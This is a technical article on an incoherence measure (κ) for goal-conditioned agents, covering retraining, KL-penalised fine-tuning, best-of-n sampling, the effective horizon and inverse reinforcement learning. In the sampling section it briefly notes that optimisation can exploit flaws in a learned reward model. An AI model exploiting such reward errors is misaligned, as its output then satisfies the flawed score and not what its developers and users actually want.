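The third procedure in the theorem keeps the prior fixed and changes the reward. Levine absorbs a non-uniform prior into the reward by adding the prior's logarithm. Karwowski and Douglas use the conditioned policy in place of the prior. They condition on the reward, add the logarithm of the resulting policy to the original reward, condition on this new reward, and repeat.

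If the prior is uniform, this reproduces G in every round, even with random transitions. Adding log π(a|s) to the reward multiplies the action's weight by π(a|s), which is how the current policy enters G. The theorem covers all priors, but its proof assumes a uniform one on the grounds that any other prior could be folded into the reward, which isn't valid.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a weak action that succeeds half the time and a strong one that always succeeds, and the prior assigns the weak action probability 0.8.

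| Round | Weak action under retraining | Weak action under folding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

Folding converges to the wrong action because each round applies the prior again. The prior favours the weak action by 4 to 1, which outweighs the strong action's 2 to 1 advantage in success. Folding the prior into the reward at the start makes no difference, since each round then adds that reward again. A version that works first conditions a uniform distribution on the original reward plus the log of the prior. In later rounds, the log of the latest policy replaces the log of the prior.

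Some methods count the prior repeatedly on purpose. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies a language model whose reward is its own log-probabilities. The best policy under a KL penalty is then the original distribution raised to a power and rescaled, so answers the model already favoured become even more likely.

Karwowski and Douglas also define a cumulative version, which adds the log of the policy to the previous round's reward instead of the original one. With a uniform prior and deterministic transitions, the log-probabilities along a trajectory sum to its current total reward plus a constant. Each round therefore doubles the differences in total reward between trajectories, so α takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

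The theorem equates the k-th cumulative policy with 2^k rounds of retraining, but the correct number is 2^(k−1), because the paper defines the first cumulative policy as conditioning on the original reward, which is one round. In the race, the fourth cumulative policy therefore matches eight rounds and takes the ridge with probability 0.83, whereas sixteen rounds would give 0.98.

### When transitions are random

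Retraining and temperature are no longer linked when transitions are random. Karwowski and Douglas give an example with one choice between two actions and two possible outcomes, which lead to success with probability 1/3 and 2/3. Action 1 leads to the worse outcome three times in four, and action 2 leads to each outcome half the time. Action 1 therefore succeeds with probability 5/12, and action 2 with probability 6/12.

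Two rounds of retraining from an even split weight each action by the square of its success chance, so the probability of action 1 is 25/(25 + 36) = 25/61, or 0.410. (This result appears as the first round in the main text but, correctly, as the second in the appendix.) Doubling the rewards instead squares the success chance of each outcome before averaging over the outcomes, so the two actions score 7/36 and 10/36, and the probability of action 1 is 7/17, or 0.412.

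The difference between retraining and scaling the rewards is tiny after two rounds but grows. Retraining multiplies the odds of action 1 by 5/6 each round, so its probability approaches zero. Multiplying the rewards by an ever larger α instead shrinks the worse outcome's effect on the policy toward zero. Action 1 reaches the better outcome half as often as action 2, so its probability approaches 1/3 and the agent never becomes optimal.

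In other cases a lower temperature leads to the wrong action. For example, an agent might choose between an action that always has a 1/2 chance of success and a gamble that leads to certain success with probability 0.3 and certain failure otherwise. Retraining converges to the first action. But with doubled rewards, the first action scores 0.25 while the gamble still scores 0.3, and larger values of α widen the gap.

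### Training with an anchor

Many training methods for language models penalise the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) recall in *BOND* that, with a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference times exp(reward/β). In a deterministic task, 1/β rounds of retraining from the reference produce this same policy. Further training towards the penalised objective doesn't move the policy beyond this optimum.

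One such method is GRPO, which was used in training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It compares several answers to the same question and adjusts the strength of the reward to the model's current success rate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) proved that with yes-or-no rewards and a fixed reference model, the success rate converges, under mild assumptions, to a value above the reference model's. With β = 5, for example, his formula takes a success rate of 0.625 to 0.723.

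Replacing the reference with the newest policy removes this stopping point. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) observes that, for image generators, each replacement can add another exponential factor. Applying G repeatedly accumulates factors in the same way. Whether a retrained model drifts past the coherent policy therefore depends partly on whether its developers keep the reference fixed.

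### Paying during training or at run time

An alternative to retraining a model is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing several answers from the model and keeping the best. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional answer brings a smaller benefit. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as doing this search once, during training, instead of for every input. Karwowski and Douglas propose using their theorem to calculate how much sampling a given amount of fine-tuning replaces.

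In a deterministic environment, rejection sampling from the prior can exactly reproduce the trajectory distribution of a policy retrained for k rounds. The sampler draws a complete trajectory, accepts it with probability exp(kR), and otherwise draws again. In the race, this takes an average of 1.6 draws to match one round of retraining and 2.7 to match five. In the ten-card game, matching nine rounds takes 512 draws per game.

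Ordinary best-of-n behaves differently because it uses only the ranking of the answers. Karwowski and Douglas say that each phase of retraining is equivalent to a linear increase in the number of samples, but it is the inverse temperature that increases linearly. In the ten-card game, nine rounds of retraining give the winning sequence of ten diamonds a probability of one half. Picking the best of nine random games yields that sequence less than 1% of the time, and reaching one half takes 710 samples.

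Sessa and colleagues' analysis explains the discrepancy. They show that best-of-n is the exact optimum of a problem with a KL penalty of strength 1/(n − 1), so n does act as an inverse temperature. But the reward in that problem is roughly the logarithm of the share of reference answers that an answer equals or beats. A game that opens with a heart equals or beats 1,023 of the 1,024 possible games, so its reward is almost as high as that of ten diamonds, although it wins only half as often.

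Training on the selected answers and repeating the process closes much of the gap. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of n answers from a model that already produces best-of-n answers is the same as taking the best of n² from the original. Their method trains a model to imitate best-of-n with a small n, then repeats the training with the result as the new reference. Ten perfect rounds with n = 2 would equal the best of 1,024 samples and give ten diamonds a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.67 after ten rounds of G.

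Measurements on language models suggest that the exchange rate varies widely between tasks. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs that draw pictures. It estimates that an early checkpoint would need between 1 million and 100 million samples to match later ones, and contrasts this with earlier work on mathematics, where 100 to 1,000 were enough. The larger figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, so they indicate only a rough scale, but the toy games also show that the rate depends heavily on how rare good trajectories are under the prior.

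Retraining also reduces the variety of a policy's actions, which a single success rate doesn't measure. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) recounts findings that reinforcement learning tends to raise a language model's success on one attempt but lower the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, because the answers become less varied. G concentrates a policy on fewer trajectories in the same way, and this loss of entropy also makes κ at δ = 1 rise again.

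Neither exact retraining with G nor sampling can find a trajectory that the original model never produces. Retraining with G only reweights trajectories that already have positive probability. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites work finding that reinforcement learning rarely solves problems the base model misses on every try, but it also cites evidence that longer training can solve them.

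Both also depend on the reward being right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that when a learned reward model has flaws, a larger n can make it easier to find answers that exploit them. Retraining has the same risk because after k rounds the factor exp(kR) magnifies any error in R.

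## What have experiments found?

The experiments on incoherence are few and small. In one, retraining improved a tic-tac-toe player, but its incoherence under the 2024 definition fell and then rose. In small random environments, the 2026 measure correlates weakly with how misleading a random policy's values are, and strongly with low returns during the first few rounds of retraining.

### A tic-tac-toe player

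Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, recorded 10,000 of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and fine-tuned it on them. They did two rounds of this, ran the experiment four times and averaged the results. A win scored 1 and a draw 1/2. The KL columns give the divergence from the model conditioned on winning to the unconditioned model, as in the 2024 definition.

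| | Score moving first | Score moving second | KL moving first | KL moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.7125 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Almost all the improvement came in the first round. The second round raised the first-player score by only 0.01, which is less than two standard errors even if we ignore differences between training runs. The model moved first in every game used for fine-tuning, yet it also got better at moving second.

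The rise in KL is consistent with the theory, which implies only that the old measure vanishes in the limit. Conditioning on success changes a choice most when the agent doesn't yet pick one option almost every time. Suppose an agent picks a sure success 10% of the time and a 1/2 chance of success otherwise. Under exact retraining, its incoherence by the 2024 definition starts at 0.031 nats, goes to 0.046, 0.058, 0.058 and 0.046 over the next four rounds, and then keeps falling. A game has many such choices at different points in this rise and fall, so their total can go up or down in any given round. Two rounds are too few to show the limit.

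Douglas and colleagues got a clearer result in a companion experiment on delusion. A model learned to open a 15-switch padlock from experts who knew the code. Part of the code changed from game to game. Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts cut the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18.

### 140 random trees

Karwowski and Douglas studied the 2026 measure in environments small enough for exact calculation. They generated 140 random decision trees with 2 to 4 actions, horizons of 3 to 6, and 4 to 122 states. In each tree, they conditioned a uniform prior on success once and calculated κ at δ = 1 for the resulting policy.

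They compared κ with a score they call misalignment, the share of decisions in which the action ranked highest by the random policy's values is not optimal, with each state weighted by how often the random policy visits it. In the mountain race, those values wrongly rank the forest highest at the first fork but correctly rank the upper path highest on the ridge, and either path is optimal in the forest. The misalignment is 1/2 because the first fork accounts for half of the random policy's decisions.

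Across the 140 trees, the correlation between misalignment and κ was 0.395, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.245 to 0.526. Some correlation is expected, because both quantities depend on how the values change once later choices improve. But κ also reflects changes in the ratios between values, while misalignment reflects only a change in which action has the highest value. Suppose forest runs succeed with probability 0.4 instead of 0.75. The ridge now looks better even to the coin-tosser, so misalignment is zero. The goal-conditioned runner still takes the ridge too rarely, and its κ is 0.057 nats, close to the 0.059 in the original race.

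The correlation holds only at temperatures near δ = 1. Karwowski and Douglas suggest that κ becomes too variable at low temperatures and uninformative at high ones, but say they have no satisfactory explanation for the exact pattern. Part of the reason may be that, with a uniform prior, κ isolates the mistake about later choices only at δ = 1. At δ = 0.1, the goal-conditioned runner has a κ of 1.11 nats, but even a runner who is perfectly coherent at δ = 1 has a κ of 0.60 nats.

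### The effective horizon

The comparison with random-policy values comes from research on a different question, why deep reinforcement learning often works well even though it explores mostly at random. Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error, and in the worst case random exploration takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for the property that separates easy environments from hard ones.

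Researchers built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen games and 33 grid worlds. They used a program to list every state and transition in each environment, in some cases tens of millions of states, so that they could calculate the random policy's values exactly. They then ran PPO, a popular deep learning algorithm, for five million steps.

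| Is it optimal to take the best action under the random policy's values? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and in 29% of the others.

The effective horizon turns this yes-or-no property into a number. It is based on a simple algorithm called GORP, which chooses one action at a time. At each step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, finishes each attempt with random moves, and repeats this m times per sequence. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions and T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience in total, which equals T² times A to the power k + log_A m. For each k, let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is then

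H = the smallest value of k + log_A m_k over all k

A task with a low H needs little systematic search, because random play starting a few steps ahead is enough to identify the best action. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about equal to the number of steps in the task. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2.

Environments with higher bounds based on H generally required more experience to learn. The rank correlation between the bounds and the experience needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, another standard algorithm. By comparison, the correlation between the experience PPO needed and the experience DQN needed was 0.77. Laidlaw and colleagues caution that H does not account for generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar states.

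*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later extended the idea beyond deterministic environments. It modified environments so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the modified environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues) tested the opposite case, using 43 environments with long effective horizons but few states and short episodes. PPO solved 8 of them and DQN solved 12.

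Karwowski and Douglas connected the BRIDGE result to their own two questions: what works when later choices follow the prior, and what works when they follow a good policy. If acting on the random policy's values is optimal, both questions lead to the same action. They therefore estimated H for small trees and compared it with κ. The correlation was 0.244, with an interval from 0.082 to 0.394.

It isn't clear which trees this second test used. According to the main text, it reused the 140 from the first test, but according to the appendix, half of those had random transitions and the second test used only deterministic trees. The interval is as wide as 140 trees would give, and 70 would give roughly 0.01 to 0.45, so it seems most likely that the second test used a separate set of 140 deterministic trees.

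### Do the correlations explain when deep learning works?

Across the trees, misalignment accounts for about 16% of the variance in κ, and the effective horizon for about 6%. These correlations are too weak to support Karwowski and Douglas's suggestion that deep reinforcement learning approximates naive goal conditioning and that this gives the effective horizon a theoretical justification.

They also didn't run any deep learning algorithm, so κ is linked to PPO only indirectly, through H. Even if the correlations of 0.244 and 0.81 applied to the same environments, the correlation between κ and PPO's difficulty could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.77.

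Some of the association may reflect task length. Nothing follows the last decision, so at that point the random policy's values are correct and a uniform prior conditioned on success has no incoherence at δ = 1. Misalignment and κ can therefore arise only at earlier decisions, and longer trees have more of them. The effective horizon can also be larger in longer tasks. Karwowski and Douglas checked that outliers didn't produce their results, but report no adjustment for length.

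In very small environments, H can also be low because of lucky guesses. Suppose each outcome in the mountain race gives a reward equal to its chance of success. With k = 1 and a single random run per trail, the ridge run succeeds half the time. GORP then chooses the ridge over the forest, whose reward is 3/4, and goes on to find the upper path, which is the best policy. H is therefore 1, its lowest possible value, even though this example shows how misleading the prior can be. With two runs per trail, the chance of finding the best policy drops from 1/2 to 1/4. Simulations would sometimes estimate H as 1 and sometimes as 2. The results are closer to what one would hope in the card games, where H rises from 2 with three cards to 9 with ten, and κ rises from 0.23 to 1.07 nats.

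The proposed mechanism also has a gap, because PPO repeatedly trains on its own actions. This process corrects the mistake about later choices, so a finished PPO agent shouldn't resemble a policy that has been conditioned only once. The mechanism is more plausible early in training. If the random policy's values point away from the ridge, the first updates make ridge runs rarer, and an agent with limited data may never collect enough of them to recover. The 36 environments where the random policy's values mislead and PPO fails are consistent with both this account and the simpler one that good trajectories are hard to find by chance. Researchers could use BRIDGE's complete tables to calculate κ for PPO at successive stages of training, which could help separate the two explanations.

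### Incoherence as a training monitor

Karwowski and Douglas also propose using incoherence to monitor training. They applied the retraining operator G four times in each of the 140 environments, starting from a uniform policy, and compared the expected reward with negative κ at δ = 1. The correlation averaged 0.978 within individual environments and was 0.863 when they pooled all the data.

These figures are high, but the test is easy to pass because retraining raises the return every round, so anything else that moves steadily in one direction will correlate with it. Over rounds 1 to 4 of the mountain race, expected reward has a correlation of 0.90 with negative κ and above 0.999 with the round number.

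The correlation also depends on the stopping point. κ at a fixed temperature eventually rises again, so the same correlation over rounds 3 to 6 of the race is −0.92. Lowering δ as training proceeds would avoid this in exact retraining, where the number of rounds determines the right temperature, but an ordinary training run has no such count.

Developers can already see the return, so monitoring incoherence would be useful only if it revealed something more, such as whether another round of training will help or which decisions the agent gets wrong because it misjudges itself. Nobody appears to have tested either use. Monitoring would also take a lot of computation in a large environment, where developers would have to estimate the values.

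### Language models and their own estimates

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a study applying the 2026 measure to a trained neural network. Karwowski and Douglas say the natural next step is to apply it to sequence models trained on synthetic data, such as chess games with a controlled mix of players. However, researchers have studied the related question of whether language models act on the information they have about their options.

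*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing incoherence. One of its two tasks was WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores each purchase from 0 to 1. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, the researchers let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the scores. This average reflects the model's own later choices, as a measure of incoherence requires. Between two clicks, the three models preferred the one with the lower average in 45% to 51% of the decisions.

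An average over 40 runs can be off by about 0.08, enough to reverse close comparisons. But a simple linear readout of the models' internal activations picked the better click 80% to 84% of the time, so the rankings can't be mostly noise. The result suggests that these models depart substantially from their own values, though it covers only the order of two options, not how much value each error loses. The models (two versions of Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B) are also far from the strongest available in late 2026.

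In the other task, a small grid with obstacles, Luo and colleagues valued each move by the length of the shortest remaining path. That assumes perfect play afterwards, so a model that avoids a short route because it would get lost there counts as wrong even if it is coherent.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, inferred GPT-OSS-20B's values from its behaviour in a grid world. They measured how much value the model lost, on average, by not taking the best action under its estimated beliefs. This loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. The result is weak evidence about coherence, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. Some of the measured loss may come from inferred values that fit the model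 badly.

Other studies ask the model for its estimates directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models stated their chance of success and then accepted or declined. Their decisions were roughly rational given the stated chances, but those chances were too high. The runner makes the opposite error, because it underrates what it will do later. The study doesn't rule out incoherence in how models choose individual actions, since those choices may not depend on the chances the models state.

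*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a test in which models could answer a question or abstain, with a penalty for wrong answers that varied from 0 to 100. The models' stated confidence was informative, but raising the penalty hardly changed how often they answered. The two findings are compatible if a model acts whenever its confidence passes some fixed level. Because that rule ignores the stakes, it can fail badly when they change, even if it looks rational when they are constant.

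Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, asked three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters what they believed about an opponent's hidden cards or other private information, and checked whether their moves were best responses to those beliefs. Where the moves varied with the situation, the match rate was above chance by 0.19 for one model and 0.17 for another, and slightly below chance for the third. As in the grid task, the values assume later play by a near-equilibrium strategy rather than by the model itself. Kingston and colleagues also decided against using KL divergence to compare beliefs, because it would have been infinite where the models gave some probability to impossible states. Anyone who calculates κ for a language model will face the same difficulty with actions that never succeed in the sampled continuations.

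The largest gap in the evidence is still on long tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) observes that the evidence that agents fail to act on what they know comes mostly from probes and single decisions, or from comparisons with a reference policy that has information the agent lacks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) is an example of the first kind. In a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards, 89% of a model's written calculations identified the right option, but its actions often didn't follow them. Each choice in that task affects what the model learns but not which options it has next. Incoherence should matter most in tasks where an early move helps only if many good moves follow it. For those tasks, the published evidence still consists of toy games and trees with at most six steps.

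## Does the verdict depend on what the agent is assumed to value?

Calculating κ requires a known reward and a rule for valuing the future, and the verdict depends on both. The goal-conditioned runner is incoherent if it values only the outcome of the race, but the same policy is perfectly coherent if the runner also values acting randomly or acting like the recorded runners. An evaluator who is free to choose the reward can find one that makes almost any given policy coherent.

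### When randomness has value

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward while acting as randomly as possible. Its objective adds the entropy of each choice to the reward, multiplied by a temperature α. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, argue that such an agent keeps exploring without wasting time on clearly bad options, and that it splits its choices evenly among options that look equally good. At α = 1, and without discounting, their values are

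Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], averaging over the next state s′

V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − log π(a|s)], averaging over actions a drawn from π

The term −log π(a|s) is the entropy bonus. V includes it, so Q includes a bonus for randomness in every later choice. The recursion behind κ has no such bonus, and it averages chances of success instead of rewards.

Soft Actor-Critic alternates between estimating these values for the current policy and picking a new policy that has the smallest KL divergence, in each state, to the softmax of the old policy's Q-values. This is nearly the comparison used in κ, with the arguments of the divergence in the same order, but κ compares a policy with the softmax of its own Q-values instead of its predecessor's. That difference disappears once the updates stop changing the policy. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions and exact calculations,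 no update lowers the values and the process converges to the best policy available for reward plus entropy.

For the goal-conditioned runner, the entropy bonus changes the comparison between the trails:

| | Expected reward to come | Entropy of the second turn | Value with entropy bonus | exp(value) | Chance of success, as used in κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Forest | −0.288 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

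The forest is now worth 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, because the runner can take either path there. The softmax gives the ridge a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4 and the forest 0.6. The goal-conditioned runner chooses with the same probabilities, so its divergence is zero instead of 0.059 nats.

The same thing happens in any deterministic task where every route has the same number of choices and every choice has the same number of options. A uniform prior then makes all trajectories equally likely, and conditioning that prior on success gives the best policy for reward plus entropy at α = 1. After k rounds of retraining, the policy is the best one at α = 1/k and its divergence is exactly zero, while κ at δ = 1/k only approaches zero.

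This defence works only if the runner values randomness quite highly. At temperature α, the forest is worth log(3/4) + α log 2, which exceeds the ridge's value of 0 only if α is above 0.415. A runner that values entropy less than that should prefer the ridge.

With random transitions, the two verdicts can be reversed. In the earlier choice between a sure reward of −1 and a gamble on 0 or −3, the agent conditioned on success gambles with probability 0.588 and has a κ of zero. With an entropy bonus at α = 1, the gamble is worth its average reward of −1.5, so the softmax policy assigns it probability 0.378. The conditioned agent's policy diverges from this softmax policy by 0.090 nats.

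### Paying to depart from the prior

The entropy bonus rewards having many options, which can look odd. If the forest had ten equally good paths instead of two, it would be worth 7.5, and the best policy for reward plus entropy would go there 88% of the time. A runner who picks paths at random, conditioned on success, would still go there 60% of the time, because the chance of success through the forest would still be 3/4.

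A KL penalty towards the prior avoids this difference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the objective that developers commonly use to fine-tune language models, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the new model to the original one. The best policy, as noted earlier, is the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. Call it π*, and let Z be the sum before rescaling. The objective can then be written as

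J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, so maximising J means bringing π as close as possible to π*. When β = 1 and exp(reward) is a probability of success, π* is the original model conditioned on success, so penalised training and goal conditioning have the same target.

Korbak and colleagues treat a whole text as a single action. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for trajectories with many steps. In a deterministic environment, the goal-conditioned policy is therefore optimal for the penalised objective however long the task is. With random transitions, the policy may not be optimal, because π* can depend on lucky transitions.

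In the race, a runner that always takes the upper path on the ridge departs from a coin toss and incurs a penalty of ln 2, which lowers the ridge's value from 1 to 1/2. In the forest the runner still tosses a coin and incurs no penalty, so the forest's value is 3/4. These values equal the coin-tosser's chances of success, but here they don't come from a mistake. The runner can know that it will turn correctly and still count the penalty for doing so. In the ten-card game, the nine diamonds after the first carry a total penalty of 9 ln 2, which explains why the conditioned player so rarely starts the winning sequence.

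Three runners who all toss a coin in the forest show how much depends on the standard:

| Runner | Success probability | Expected reward | KL to the prior | Reward minus KL | κ at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned | 0.85 | −0.173 | 0.297 | −0.470 | 0.059 |
| Takes the ridge with probability 4/7 | 0.893 | −0.123 | 0.406 | −0.530 | 0 |
| Always takes the ridge | 1 | 0 | 1.386 | −1.386 | 0.560 |

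Each runner is best by a different standard. The goal-conditioned runner has the highest penalised reward, the second runner has the lowest κ, and the third wins every race.

Karwowski and Douglas discuss the penalised objective only for single-step tasks, where they state that maximising it gives the Boltzmann-coherent policy. That result also requires a uniform prior, because the soft policy in κ does not depend on the prior. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a weak action that succeeds half the time and a strong one that always succeeds. With a prior of 0.8 on the weak action, the policy that maximises the penalised objective takes it with probability 2/3, but the coherent policy at δ = 1 takes it with probability 1/3.

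### Mistake or preference?

Whether the runner's choice is a mistake depends on whether anyone benefits when the runner stays close to the prior. For language models, there is a good case that someone does. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model trained only to maximise reward ends up producing only the highest-scoring text, or a few tied ones, and that in practice its writing becomes less fluent and more repetitive. They argue this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, but acknowledge that when translating or summarising, one may want only the best output.

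The race is closer to the second case. Nobody gains anything when a runner resembles a coin-tosser, and the goal-conditioned runner loses 15% of its races. For an agent deployed to reach a goal, κ's assumption that only success counts seems the better default. A penalty that developers added to keep training stable is weak evidence of what users want from the finished agent.

We can't infer from the training method which description fits a given model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. A model trained without a penalty may therefore behave much like one trained with one.

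In a deterministic task, the runner's actions can't show which description is right either, since both imply the same policy. Its predictions might, because a runner that misjudges its second turn expects to succeed half the time after taking the ridge, while a runner that incurs a penalty expects to succeed every time.

### Why κ is not a regret

Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy. For reward plus entropy, it is the divergence from the optimal soft policy, weighted by the agent's own visits:

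regret(π) = α Σ_t Σ_s d_t(s) × KL(π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s))

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* also proves this equality for discounted tasks. The optimal soft policy π* is the same for every agent, but κ compares each agent with its own soft policy.

A lemma in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) shows why that matters. For any two policies π and π′, the difference in total value is the average advantage of π's actions relative to π′, minus α times the divergence from π to π′. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the average under π′, after counting entropy. If π′ is optimal, every advantage is zero and only the divergence term remains. If π′ is the agent's own soft policy, the advantages usually aren't zero, so the divergence alone doesn't give the difference in value. Even the full difference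 would only compare the agent with its own soft policy, which may be bad.

The table shows both divergences at α = 1, again for runners who toss a coin in the forest. The best possible total of reward and entropy is log 2.5, or 0.916.

| Runner | Regret = divergence from the optimal soft policy | Divergence from own soft policy, with entropy bonus | κ at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |
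| Takes the ridge with probability 4/7 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Always ridge, turns correctly | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.560 |
| Always forest, would turn wrongly on the ridge | 0.511 | 0 | 0 |

The first three runners' second turns are already optimal, so their own values are correct and the two divergences agree. The last runner still scores zero against its own soft policy, so the entropy bonus does not fix the problem of the blunder the agent never reaches.

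Regret in this sense also does not measure success, since the runner who wins every race has the most regret. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* treats the gap between the two optima as a bias and suggests reducing it by lowering the temperature during training or by switching off the entropy bonus after a first phase.

### A reward for every policy

So far the reward has been fixed. If it can be chosen freely, any policy π that gives every action a positive probability can be made consistent by setting the reward to r(s, a) = log π(a|s). At the last step, Q equals this reward, so exp Q is π(a|s). This sums to 1 over the actions, so the optimal soft value of every state is log 1 = 0. At the step before, the next state therefore adds no value, and the same calculation applies there and at every earlier step. The optimal policy for this reward plus entropy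 at α = 1 is therefore π itself.

Many other rewards work as well. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, at temperature 1, the rewards that make π optimal are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]

where f is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. The f terms reward the agent for moving between states in a way that cancels over a whole trajectory. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the version for a fixed number of steps and policies that change over time: for each choice of f that is zero at the end, there is exactly one such reward, and f is then the optimal soft value.

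The reward log π doesn't generally bring κ to zero, because κ leaves out the entropy of later choices. For the goal-conditioned runner, log π is just the original total reward minus 0.916 on every trajectory it takes, so κ stays at 0.059. But a small change is enough. The reward

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − log Σ_b π(b|s)²

gives every state a soft value of zero under κ's own recursion, and the soft policy at δ = 1 is then π. (Subtracting a constant keeps the rewards at or below zero.) In the race, this amounts to saying that a forest finish always counts as a success and a ridge finish counts two times in three. The runner then has chances of 2/3 and 1 on the two trails, and its split of 0.4 and 0.6 is perfectly coherent. It simply likes the forest.

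Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the same reasoning to language models. A model scores each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. One can always read these scores as the optimal soft Q-values for some reward, though they warn that this reward may be badly behaved. They use the idea to analyse direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The implied reward for each token is β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference models.

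This implied reward can be informative. Rafailov and colleagues altered a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management. The implied reward singled out the altered tokens, although training had used only judgements of whole answers. But the implied reward is useless for testing coherence, because the model is optimal for it by construction, and a badly trained model would pass the test as easily as a good one.

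Research on imitation already uses the word "coherence" for this construction. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour, then derives a reward for which that policy is optimal, and calls this property coherence. The derived reward is a starting point for further training. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tune larger models. Both papers fit a reward to an existing policy, whereas κ tests a policy against a fixed reward.

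### Applying κ when the goal is unknown

If an evaluator doesn't know what an agent wants, a positive κ has at least two explanations. The agent may be incoherent, or the evaluator may have assumed the wrong goal. Fitting the reward to the agent's behaviour in the same task removes the second explanation, but then the test can no longer detect incoherence, because some reward always fits.

Observing the agent in more than one environment helps narrow down its reward. The f terms depend on the transitions and the discount factor, so each environment allows a different family of rewards, and the true reward must belong to all of them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing an agent with the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant.

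Small changes to the race can separate explanations that fit the original equally well. Suppose the organisers close either the path to the chasm or one of the forest paths, and that the prior chooses evenly among the open paths. The probability of taking the ridge is then:

| Explanation of the runner's behaviour | Original race | Chasm path closed | One forest path closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges its second turn, or pays to depart from the prior | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
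| Values randomness at α = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Prefers forest finishes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An evaluator could fit a reward in the original race and use it to calculate κ in the others. With the "likes the forest" reward, a runner who misjudges its second turn scores zero in the original race by construction, but 0.060 nats once the path to the chasm is closed. A runner who really prefers to finish in the forest scores zero in every race.

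This still requires an assumption about how the agent turns values into choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that replacing entropy with another measure of randomness changes the reward inferred from the same behaviour. An agent that always takes its best action reveals even less, since its choices show which action is best but not by how much.

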